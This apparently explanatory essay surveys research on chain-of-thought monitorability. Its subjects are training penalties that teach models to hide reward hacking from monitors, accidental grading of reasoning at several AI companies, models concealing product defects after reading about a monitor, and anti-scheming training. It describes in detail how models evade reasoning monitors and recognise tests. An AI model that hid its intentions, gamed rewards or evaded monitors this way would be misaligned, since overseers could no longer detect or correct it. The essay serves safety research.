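OpenAI ran its experiment on its own model and coding tasks, so other researchers had to build their own versions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They showed it two tests for each programming problem and held back a third. Code that passed the first two but failed the third counted as cheating. They had first trained the model on a few examples of cheating, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would start cheating without that training.

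When the model was penalised by a monitor that read its reasoning, it cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it went back to cheating, and the monitor no longer caught it. This closely matches the OpenAI result, which also showed an early drop in cheating.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning still contained the information that the monitor needed. For each attempt, they compared how likely the model was to write that code after the reasoning from that attempt and after the reasoning from its other attempts at the same problem. If the reasoning reveals what the model is about to do, the first probability should be much higher. The gap shrank as the monitor's accuracy fell. This suggests that the reasoning had come to reveal less about the code, and that the monitor wasn't just failing to recognise new wording. If so, even a better monitor would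 have found little useful information in the reasoning.

The penalised models' reasoning was still easy to read. Another AI model rated how well a person could follow it and gave it between 3.95 and 4 out of 4. A developer therefore can't rely on garbled text as a warning sign.

A model's reasoning can also stop revealing a shortcut without being penalised, as happened in two other tasks. In one, the model got full reward for any negative answer to a maths problem. In the other, it translated mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean and was rewarded for any valid Lean, even if the meaning had changed. Adding a penalty on the reasoning made the problem worse in both tasks.

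### Repairing a model that hides its cheating

Anwar and colleagues then used the gap as a reward, so that the model scored higher when its reasoning helped to predict its code. When they combined this reward with the penalty, the model gradually stopped cheating on the programming problems and never started cheating on the maths problems. It still cheated on the Lean task, but less.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tried a similar reward on a model that had already learned to evade a monitor. They picked a version that often cheated without revealing it, so the starting point was worse than a typical one. The new training used no monitor and no labels of which attempts were cheating. It also limited how far the model could change the code it wrote after a given piece of reasoning, which made it harder for the model to raise its score by giving old phrases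 new meanings. The table converts their percentages to counts per 1,000 attempts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheated | 863 | 266 |
| Cheats that the monitor caught | 12 | 99 |
| False alarms | 4 | 29 |
| Total flags | 16 | 128 |
| Attempts that passed every test | 112 | 486 |

The monitor's flags rose eightfold while cheating fell by more than two-thirds, so anyone judging the model by those flags would have concluded that its conduct had become far worse. The repair was also incomplete, since the monitor still missed about 167 cheats in every 1,000 attempts.

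### Penalising the act instead of the text

The results might have been very different if OpenAI had penalised the edits to the tests. An honest-looking chain of thought doesn't help a model whose reward depends on what it did to the code. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this kind of penalty by taking away reward whenever a check of the true outcome showed that a model had cheated. Cheating fell, and the model kept getting better at the real task. Cheating also fell on programming problems outside the training tasks. With larger penalties, the rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

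To penalise cheating actions, the developer has to know when the model cheated. In these experiments the researchers had built the loophole, so they knew what to check. A company training a model on thousands of kinds of tasks doesn't know all the loopholes, which is why it wants to read the model's reasoning. A penalty on actions can also miss some cheats, and training will then favour those.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models against detectors that read a model's internal activity, not its text. According to Zhou and Tao, who built on that work, models became honest when the penalty from the detector and the penalty for drifting too far from the original model were both strong enough. When the drift penalty was weak, they often cheated and evaded the detector. The drift penalty could help because a model that stays close to its starting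 point has less room to develop new ways of cheating.

Chance also affects the outcome. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a small model on programming problems with a penalty based on how early in its reasoning it settled on its final answer, since settling early can be a sign of a shortcut. They ran each of two versions of the penalty three times, changing only the random starting conditions between repeats. All six runs ended with a typical monitor score of exactly zero, but tests the model had not seen showed that it cheated in 9% to 16% of attempts in three runs and in 88% to 94% in the other three.

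This monitor didn't judge wording, so it may fail differently from one that reads for intent. Six runs are also too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. But they do show that the same low score can accompany very different conduct, even when the developer changes nothing.

### The advice to leave reasoning alone

OpenAI recommended that developers of advanced reasoning models leave the chain of thought unrestricted and use it for monitoring, without applying strong training pressure directly to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, put this more strongly in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), arguing that developers should never train on whatever they use to find out how a model is misbehaving.

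Following the advice means giving up a benefit, since the penalised model did solve more tasks honestly. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could in principle keep this benefit by stopping training before obfuscation begins. In their experiment, they could tell when obfuscation began because they could undo the changes to the tests. More complex tasks may not allow such a check. A developer who had a reliable check for every task could penalise the cheating itself, and would have much less need to penalise the reasoning.

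Leaving a model's reasoning unrestricted also has commercial drawbacks. Many users like to see the reasoning, but it may contain things a company doesn't want to publish, such as details of a dangerous chemical that the model then withholds from its answer. OpenAI suggests having a separate model write a summary for users. Long reasoning is also expensive to produce, and training a model to be brief may leave a monitor with less to read. Baker and colleagues call such drawbacks a monitorability tax, which a developer might accept by releasing a slightly weaker model or spending more to run it.

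A few months later, Korbak, Balesni and a broader group of researchers gave milder advice in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but did not rule out particular kinds of training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that monitorability be a key metric in decisions about developing and releasing models. Unlike a ban on particular kinds of training, such a metric would let a company weigh a loss of monitorability against other benefits.

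A company that accepts the ban may still find it hard to keep. OpenAI used its monitor's flags to decide which bugs to fix in its training tasks. Baker and colleagues point out that this removes the shortcuts a model mentions in its reasoning and leaves the others. They say this may slightly favour cheating that the model doesn't mention, although they had found no evidence of it. Developers have also graded reasoning by accident. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that even training only on a model's answers can make its reasoning less revealing.

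### Objections to a ban

All training uses proxies, and penalising a bad answer also rewards bad answers that look good. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, has argued that there is no fundamental reason to allow training on proxies for behaviour but forbid it for what happens inside a model. On this view, experiments should determine which proxies are safe to train on. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses this argument and tentatively agrees that developers should train on some of them. The essay notes that developers made today's models mostly helpful and honest by training on imperfect judgements of their answers.

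The researcher John Wentworth accepts the same comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that penalising bad outputs also hides problems and makes the remaining ones harder to fix. Few developers could act on this argument, because they would have to give up most of the methods they use to make models behave well.

I don't think the OpenAI experiment fully answers either position, because it tested only one monitor, which nobody updated and which had no access to the model's actions.

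Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, thought the most important finding was the effect of training against an unchanging monitor. It is an open question whether regularly updating the monitor would prevent obfuscation or only delay it.

As a compromise, the essay proposes training on some monitors and keeping others only for evaluation. This is a second-monitor test, with the usual weakness that two monitors may share a blind spot. Anwar and colleagues' results also suggest that a second monitor reading the same text can't recover information the reasoning no longer contains, so at least one of the reserved monitors should check what the model did.

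Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that it was probably better not to train against the chain of thought. But he warned that this was not a complete solution, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning even if nobody had ever penalised it for including it.

Models may also become harder to monitor for reasons other than penalties. In March 2026 OpenAI still found their reasoning generally easy to monitor. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that monitoring would get harder as models become more intelligent. One reason is that models that predict text better before any further training can also do more without written reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) found this pattern in evidence from several sources.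 In December the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's own tests of unreleased models.

This matters for the OpenAI result, which was reassuring mainly because complicated cheats are harder to carry out without reasoning about them in writing. Editing a test takes almost no planning, so the penalised model could do it after reasoning about something else. Baker and colleagues expected models to need less written reasoning for complicated cheats as they improved, and the later evidence supports this.

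## Penalties that reached models' reasoning by accident or through their answers

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They gave this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

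It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

### What Google's percentages measure

The 61% is the fall in how often hacking-related words appeared in the reasoning. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the shortcuts the model took. Google also looked for features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts, and these became 26% more common during training.

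Reading the 61% as a fall in the number of openly discussed shortcuts gives a badly wrong total. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89. A 61% fall would leave 35, and since mentioned shortcuts made up 63.6% of the total by the end, the total would be about 54. Shortcuts would then have fallen by almost half, but signs of them in the model's solutions rose by a quarter.

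The two results are consistent if the 61% refers to word counts. If a model used to write "hack" five times while planning a shortcut and now writes it twice, its use of the word has fallen by 60%, but it still discusses the shortcut openly. The words can also appear when a model considers a shortcut and decides against it.

The 26% gives a better estimate of the total, if the features Google looked for track real shortcuts.

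| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these figures, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have raised slightly fewer flags at the end, even though the model was taking more shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it caught would have dropped from 89% to 64%. That drop is much smaller than in OpenAI's deliberate experiment, where the monitor ended up missing nearly all the cheating.

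The total is still uncertain, because honest solutions can share some features with shortcuts. The 26% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 12.6% of attempts or from 50% to 63%. Even so, the number of unmentioned shortcuts must have risen unless total shortcuts fell by more than 69% (1 − 11.2/36.4), and nothing in the figures suggests such a fall.

In a comparable run that Google did after it stopped showing the reasoning to whatever set the reward, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, but none of these results show that it made the model cheat more. Models often discover more shortcuts as training goes on, as OpenAI's unpenalised coding model did. The penalised model could therefore have taken more shortcuts at the end than at the start and still have taken fewer than it would have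 without the penalty. Measuring the penalty's effect on cheating would require comparing how often the models took shortcuts in the two runs.

### OpenAI's mistake and the evidence about its effects

OpenAI aims to follow its own advice not to grade models' reasoning in training, but it accidentally graded some, including in released models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some of its graders, language models that read an attempt and help set the reward, could see the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training.

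OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. Before publishing its analysis, it gave a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood mostly agreed with the conclusion but explained why the evidence couldn't rule out some worrying possibilities.

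OpenAI had checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores. A grader that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as those graders agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. OpenAI had also tracked a monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, and the score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

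In separate experiments, OpenAI tried to change properties of models' reasoning through training, such as how confident it sounded, but the amounts of training it used weren't enough. All but one of these experiments graded more attempts than the accident had affected in any released model.

Redwood's reviewer accepted that this ruled out a large, easily measured effect. A small effect is harder to exclude. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. The grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so this would involve 15 attempts in a million. The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. So few cases would hardly affect a comparison of graders. The monitorability score would also stay the same, because the rest of the reasoning wouldn't change. But over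 a long training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning that it wanted power.

Such a model would probably still give itself away if it tried to do something harmful, because it would have to reason about how to do it. But OpenAI would have lost an earlier warning that something was wrong with the model's goals. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed this kind of evidence. OpenAI staff thought the 0.1% scenario was unlikely but said they couldn't share their reasons.

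Even small effects matter because of the amount of training. OpenAI keeps that amount secret, but the reviewer guessed that the run might have involved 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's verdicts, 1.5 billion tokens would still be under pressure (10 trillion × 1.5% × 1%), which may be more than almost any published experiment on this problem has used. OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out a 1% effect, because graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway.

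The reviewer suggested measuring the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by how much rewards normally vary. This would be more informative than a finding of "no detectable effect" because it would show how much of the reward depended on the reasoning.

Overall, the reviewer thought that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused. That judgement depends a good deal on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI had added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but the reviewer wrote that the analysis would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI was selecting facts to look good.

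### Anthropic's repeated errors

In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. It did not keep to this practice with all of its next models. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that sets rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The error affected training on office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a few science and maths tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

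Code that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily grade it. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, for example, will probably ignore the reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which predict which responses people would like better, and these could easily give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning contained something people would dislike. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons.

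In one somewhat reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. So the exact wording doesn't seem to carry a hidden meaning, at least in maths. But the test can't detect the kind of omission Google found, because if the reasoning leaves out a shortcut, the paraphrase will too.

Anthropic has little confidence that any advanced model gives a complete picture of its reasoning. But it thinks that if Mythos Preview doesn't write about something, the model probably isn't reasoning about it in many steps.

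Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes other incidents. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed to grading, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided how much it wanted to avoid this. A separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Webull, a brokerage that carries company news, reported that Anthropic estimated the problem affected at least 2.7% of episodes for the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

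Redwood argued that the 8% error should have been easy to find by looking at 100 random examples of what the reward code received, as long as the person checking knew that reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. If a share p of episodes is affected, the chance that 100 random episodes include at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − p)^100.

| Model | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
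|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% | at least 93% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | under 0.01% | under 1% |

Spot checks become much less useful once the obvious errors are gone. At Anthropic's target of 0.1%, a sample of 100 episodes would include an affected one only about one time in ten. Redwood also proposed an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. A developer can run this test on any number of episodes. The test also distinguishes code that grades the reasoning from code that receives it and ignores it.

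In the same article, published before OpenAI's mistake became public, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on seemingly having kept its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Redwood pointed out that the models seemed quite willing to describe their plans to misbehave. That was true of the examples Redwood had seen, but those examples couldn't show how OpenAI had trained the models.

### Why the accidents had different effects

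Google found a clear change, OpenAI found none and Anthropic couldn't tell. These results may not conflict, because the penalties were for different things.

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict which penalties will make a model's reasoning less revealing. It divides the reward into one part that depends only on the model's output and another that depends only on the text of its reasoning. The two parts conflict if reasoning that scores well can't describe what the model has to do to earn the output reward. OpenAI's deliberate experiment had this conflict.

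Other rewards on the reasoning leave the model free to state its plans. If a developer rewarded a model for writing its reasoning in capital letters, the model could still write, in capitals, that it planned to hack the tests. Kaufmann and colleagues call such rewards orthogonal. Rewards can also be aligned, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a proof and those steps help the model reach the right answer.

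They tried different pairs of rewards on two tasks. Models either wrote code containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a program, or kept track of a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. The conflict could arise without any misconduct, as in the coin task, where a penalty on length pushed a model into abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was reasoning about.

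Google's run looks like a clear case of conflicting rewards, since the penalty targeted shortcuts, which presumably still earned reward when nothing revealed them. The graders at OpenAI and Anthropic probably had less reason to penalize openness, because when a model fills in a spreadsheet honestly, a frank account of how it did so will usually look fine to a grader. The rewards would conflict mainly in the few attempts where the model had something to hide, and an average over all attempts is weak evidence about those.

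Anthropic seems to have had a similar danger in mind when it added training tasks to stop Mythos Preview from giving itself extra access or deleting things it shouldn't. These tasks reward the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the job, so it can't get more reward by finishing the job in a forbidden way and hiding how it did so.

The strength and duration of a penalty should matter too. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards were much harder for models to learn from than the other kinds, because models tend to reason openly unless pushed hard to do otherwise. This may explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation despite the incentive for it. Redwood's reviewer assumes that a weak penalty applied for a long time can have the same effect as a strong one applied briefly, as a simple theory of training predicts. On that assumption, if the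 reasoning affects the reward only one ten-thousandth as much as everything else does, a million attempts would change the model's reasoning about as much as 100 attempts rewarded only for their reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested this at the scale of a commercial training run.

A different test at Anthropic shows how much repeated tries can help a model evade a monitor. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught, and asked the model to rewrite them to be less noticeable to the monitor. With one try, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to count as a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 tries and could learn from the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic calls the second version unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train models against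 this monitor. An accidental penalty gives a model only a score, which is less information per try, but it can continue for millions of tries.

The checks also differed in what they could detect. Google counted the model's shortcuts and how many of them the model mentioned, so it directly measured what the penalty punished. OpenAI's monitorability score covers a broad range of behaviour, and its experiments tested properties like confidence. Redwood's reviewer wanted OpenAI to repeat those experiments on something closer to the real concern, such as whether a model that occasionally mentions bad intentions stops doing so.

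### Grading only the answer

A developer who fixed every such error would still grade the model's answers, and this grading can also make the reasoning less revealing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens.

A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too, because the same network produces both. The MetLife worker's brisk telephone manner similarly carried over to her life at home.

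The other route comes from the order in which the model writes. It produces its reasoning first, and what it has written there influences the answer. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training then adjusts the model roughly as follows:

adjustment = reward for the answer × (push towards that reasoning + push towards that answer, given the reasoning)

The reward depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both terms in the brackets. As a result, whatever reasoning came before a highly rewarded answer becomes more likely.

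In an invented example, a coding model takes the same shortcut in every attempt and then writes a summary for the user. A grader reads only the summary and gives 1 point if it omits the shortcut and 0 if it mentions it. In half the attempts, the model's reasoning describes the shortcut explicitly, and the summary then mentions it 60% of the time. In the other half, the reasoning is vague, and the summary mentions the shortcut only 10% of the time. Attempts with explicit reasoning therefore earn 0.4 points on average, and those with vague reasoning earn 0.9. If each round of training scales each kind's share of attempts in proportion to its average reward, vague reasoning makes up 69% of attempts after one round and 92% after three. The reasoning becomes vaguer even though the grader never reads it, and the model still takes the shortcut in every attempt.

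A developer could block this second route by using the grader's verdict on the summary to train only the summary, which means deleting the first term in the brackets. Deleting it for every reward would hurt the model's reasoning, because a model learns to reason well partly by being rewarded for reasoning that led to correct answers. But the developer could keep the term when rewarding correctness and delete it when penalizing how an answer looks. Habits learned from writing answers could still carry over to the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Having one model write the reasoning and another write the answer should do more to prevent this, since only the second would learn to make its text look safe.

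*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces two remedies for these problems. They achieved a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training did. That is encouraging, because companies competing on performance would be reluctant to adopt a remedy that made their models noticeably worse.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt thinks this sort of spillover probably matters more than the accidents. He guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because of training. But he suspects that most of the pressure came from training on the answers, which also affected the reasoning because the models don't distinguish sharply between the two and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. He expects this to affect mainly what a model writes when it doesn't need to, such as whether it mentions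 a simple shortcut, and not how much it can work out without writing.

Pressure can also come from a part of training that doesn't judge conduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a set of coding tasks and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to use the loopholes anyway. The model's reasoning matched its actions in a run without a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but not in a run with that penalty. A possible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so writing about it counted as drift, while the cheating itself took only a few unusual lines of code. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could also be chance. The result is still a reason for caution about drift penalties, which had seemed to help keep models honest in *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

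Finally, a model can inherit habits from earlier models. Early in training, Anthropic has its models imitate transcripts from earlier models, which had imitated still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of previous ones, and Redwood's reviewer expects it to be very hard to trace what those earlier models picked up. The reviewer therefore thought companies and campaigners shouldn't concentrate too much on accidental grading of reasoning. A company could remove every penalty on reasoning from its next training run and still start from a model that had learned what to leave out.

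## Models that know about their monitor

A model can also learn what to leave out of its reasoning by reading about a monitor, as Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found in *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads to CoT Obfuscation* (2026). They trained models on invented documents that described a monitor. The documents contained no examples of reasoning, and nobody scored the models' reasoning.

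Each model played a customer-support assistant at a fictional company called NovaTech. Customers asked whether a product had a known defect, and in about half the conversations the model's instructions included engineering data showing that it did. Haskins and colleagues first trained the model on documents that taught it to hide such defects, then made two copies. They trained one copy on more documents of the same kind, and the other on documents about a monitor that checks the assistant's reasoning for signs of concealment, where detection leads to shutdown. Both copies were trained on the same number of documents, so the amount of training can't explain any difference between them.

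The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as shares of all its responses.

| | Copy that hadn't read about the monitor | Copy that had |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, and the monitor caught it | 44.7% | 12.0% |
| Deceptive, and the monitor missed it | 1.7% | 25.7% |
| All deceptive responses | 46.4% | 37.7% |

The second copy's deception rate was lower by less than a fifth, but the monitor caught almost three-quarters fewer of its deceptive responses because the monitor's recall had fallen from 96% to 32%. Undetected deception also increased in the other seven models that Haskins and colleagues tested.

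The second copy still used its reasoning to deceive. With reasoning off, the two copies deceived customers in 10.5% and 16.6% of responses. With reasoning on, the second copy's undetected deception alone came to 25.7%. But that reasoning usually no longer mentioned the defect. Another AI model judged whether each piece of reasoning could have come from a conversation about a product with no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the first copy's reasoning and 38.4% of the second's.

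A reader commenting on the study suggested that the model may not have been trying to hide its deception. It had learned a company policy against confirming internal information to outsiders, and once it also learned that something else reads its reasoning, it may have applied the same policy there. Haskins and colleagues can't say how much of the effect came from the model working out the implications of being monitored, and how much from simply learning to avoid certain ideas. The monitor misses the deception either way, but only a model that had worked out the implications would be likely to adjust to a different monitor.

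The effect was smaller when the misconduct took more planning. In a second task, the model had to write a complete command to steal login details. Detection fell by 7.4% on turns where gpt-oss-120b wrote this command, and by 22.5% on turns where it was doing something else and had only stopped mentioning the theft.

Haskins and colleagues also combined the documents with a direct penalty like the one OpenAI used on its coding model. Models that had read about the monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than models that hadn't. But the documents contained far more concentrated information about monitoring than ordinary training data does, and the monitor was probably simpler than the best ones in use. The study therefore shows that knowing about a monitor can help models learn to evade it, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

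### Replacing deception or revealing it

Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-120b with the same documents, then tried to undo the result. Before reading the documents, the model disclosed the defect 98.8% of the time. After reading them, it denied the defect in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. The researchers couldn't reproduce the result on two other models. A Qwen model learned to deny defects but not to hide its reasoning, and a Llama model didn't learn to deny them.

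To reverse the effect, they used the kind of reward that had repaired their cheating coding model, which is higher when a model's reasoning makes its answer easier to predict. For a one-word answer it is

reward = log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer after the reasoning from every attempt at the question)

Suppose the model's chance of answering "no", averaged over all its attempts at a question, is 50%. In one attempt, vague reasoning raises that chance to 60%, and the model answers "no". The reward is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. If the reasoning had clearly led to "no", raising the chance to 99%, the reward would have been about 0.68. A clear plan to lie gets the same reward as a clear plan to tell the truth, so the reward encourages openness but not honesty. Anwar and colleagues also capped the reward for the most revealing quarter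 of attempts, so that training concentrated on the others.

They distinguish two ways such training can make a model easier to monitor. In replacement, the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour, for example from a hidden denial to an honest answer. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts for 428 responses about defective products and 372 about non-defective ones.

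| | Before the further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Denials of a real defect | 238 | 105 |
| Denials the monitor caught | 94 | 98 |
| Denials the monitor missed | 144 | 7 |
| False alarms | 53 | 6 |

The number of denials fell by more than half, which is replacement, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, which suggests revelation. Because the monitor caught about as many denials after the training as before, a company that counted only confirmed cases would have seen little change.

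Recall could have risen only because the model stopped telling the lies that were hard to detect. To check this, Anwar and colleagues looked only at scenarios that produced a denial both before and after the training. Recall in those scenarios rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so the remaining deception had become easier to detect. How much denials fell is less certain. The average rate was 14.1% after 500 training steps but had risen again to 24.5% after 700, and it varied a lot between runs.

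The reward did not depend on honesty, but the model still became more honest. Anwar and colleagues think this happened because their models already readily produced open reasoning followed by a good answer, but not open reasoning followed by misconduct. They tested part of this explanation on the coding model. When the original, cheating model wrote code after reasoning taken from the repaired model, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12% after its own reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2% with the same reasoning, so almost all the improvement came from the reasoning. If a model cheated openly as readily as it solved problems openly, the same training might make it disclose its cheating without cheating less often.

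### Putting a number on monitorability

Recall alone is a poor way to compare models, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. The score that Guan and colleagues use in *Monitoring Monitorability* also counts false alarms:

score = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it leaves unflagged

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Using figures from Anwar and colleagues, the document-trained model scores about 0.36 before the further training (0.395 × 0.906) and 0.92 after it (0.931 × 0.992). Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but scores 0 on this measure.

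The score becomes unreliable when there is very little misconduct to detect. Before it read the documents, gpt-oss-120b denied a defect in only about 3 of the 428 cases, and the monitor caught none of them, so the most honest version of the model would score 0. Guan and colleagues leave out tests in which a model shows too little of the tested behaviour, and include many tests of harmless behaviour, which models show more often.

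They use three kinds of test, each of which needs some way to know what the model really did.

- An intervention test changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the model's answers change. The monitor then has to find signs that the hint influenced them. It is told that there was a hint even when there wasn't, so that its instructions are the same in both cases.
- A process test uses problems with only a few possible solutions. If a maths problem requires one of two theorems and the model gets it right, the monitor should be able to find one of them in the reasoning.
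- An outcome-property test uses tasks where the result gives the model away. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

None of these tests measures how readable the reasoning is, which matters because some of it is hard to read. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn (2025) described reading the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which mixed normal English with words like "disclaim" and "vantage" in places where they made no obvious sense. The longest transcript was about as long as *Macbeth*. Under Guan and colleagues' approach, strange wording lowers a model's score only if it makes the monitor's predictions worse, and fluent wording doesn't help if the reasoning omits what the monitor needs.

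Anwar and colleagues also had an AI judge rate reasoning more directly, scoring it from 0 to 4 on how easily a person could follow it and on whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. They multiplied the two ratings and took the square root, so perfectly readable reasoning (4) with most of the steps missing (1) scores 2. Training gpt-oss-120b to reason briefly lowered its average score on a set of difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. Their further training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

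According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs had little effect on how easy models were to monitor. A monitor also did better if someone asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies.

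OpenAI warns that models may recognise such tests and behave differently in them. This is a bigger problem for tests of honesty, because a model that recognises the test has an obvious way to pass it.

### Honest models, or models that recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study in which they tried to train models not to scheme. Scheming means pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Current models rarely have such elaborate plans, so the researchers instead measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

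The researchers wrote a short set of principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. They collected examples in which a model was given the principles, cited them and behaved well, and then trained o3 and o4-mini to imitate those examples without seeing the principles. A second round of training based rewards only on the models' actions, to avoid putting pressure on their reasoning. In some training tasks, a model could succeed only by secretly breaking a rule, and it was rewarded for declining. Others looked almost identical but had an honest solution, so a model couldn't do well by declining everything.

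Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These figures count only cases where the model's reasoning clearly showed an intention to deceive, which six people checked over several days. The count would therefore exclude covert actions by a model that had learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning. But Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, said a less strict count would roughly double all the figures, which would leave the proportional fall about the same.

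The models might also have learned to be honest only when they noticed a test. They wrote that they were probably facing a test of honesty or alignment in about 5% of attempts, up from about 2%. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning and let them continue from there. Removing such statements raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%. Adding them to reasoning that lacked them cut the rate from 24% to 18%. So recognising a test caused some of the good behaviour.

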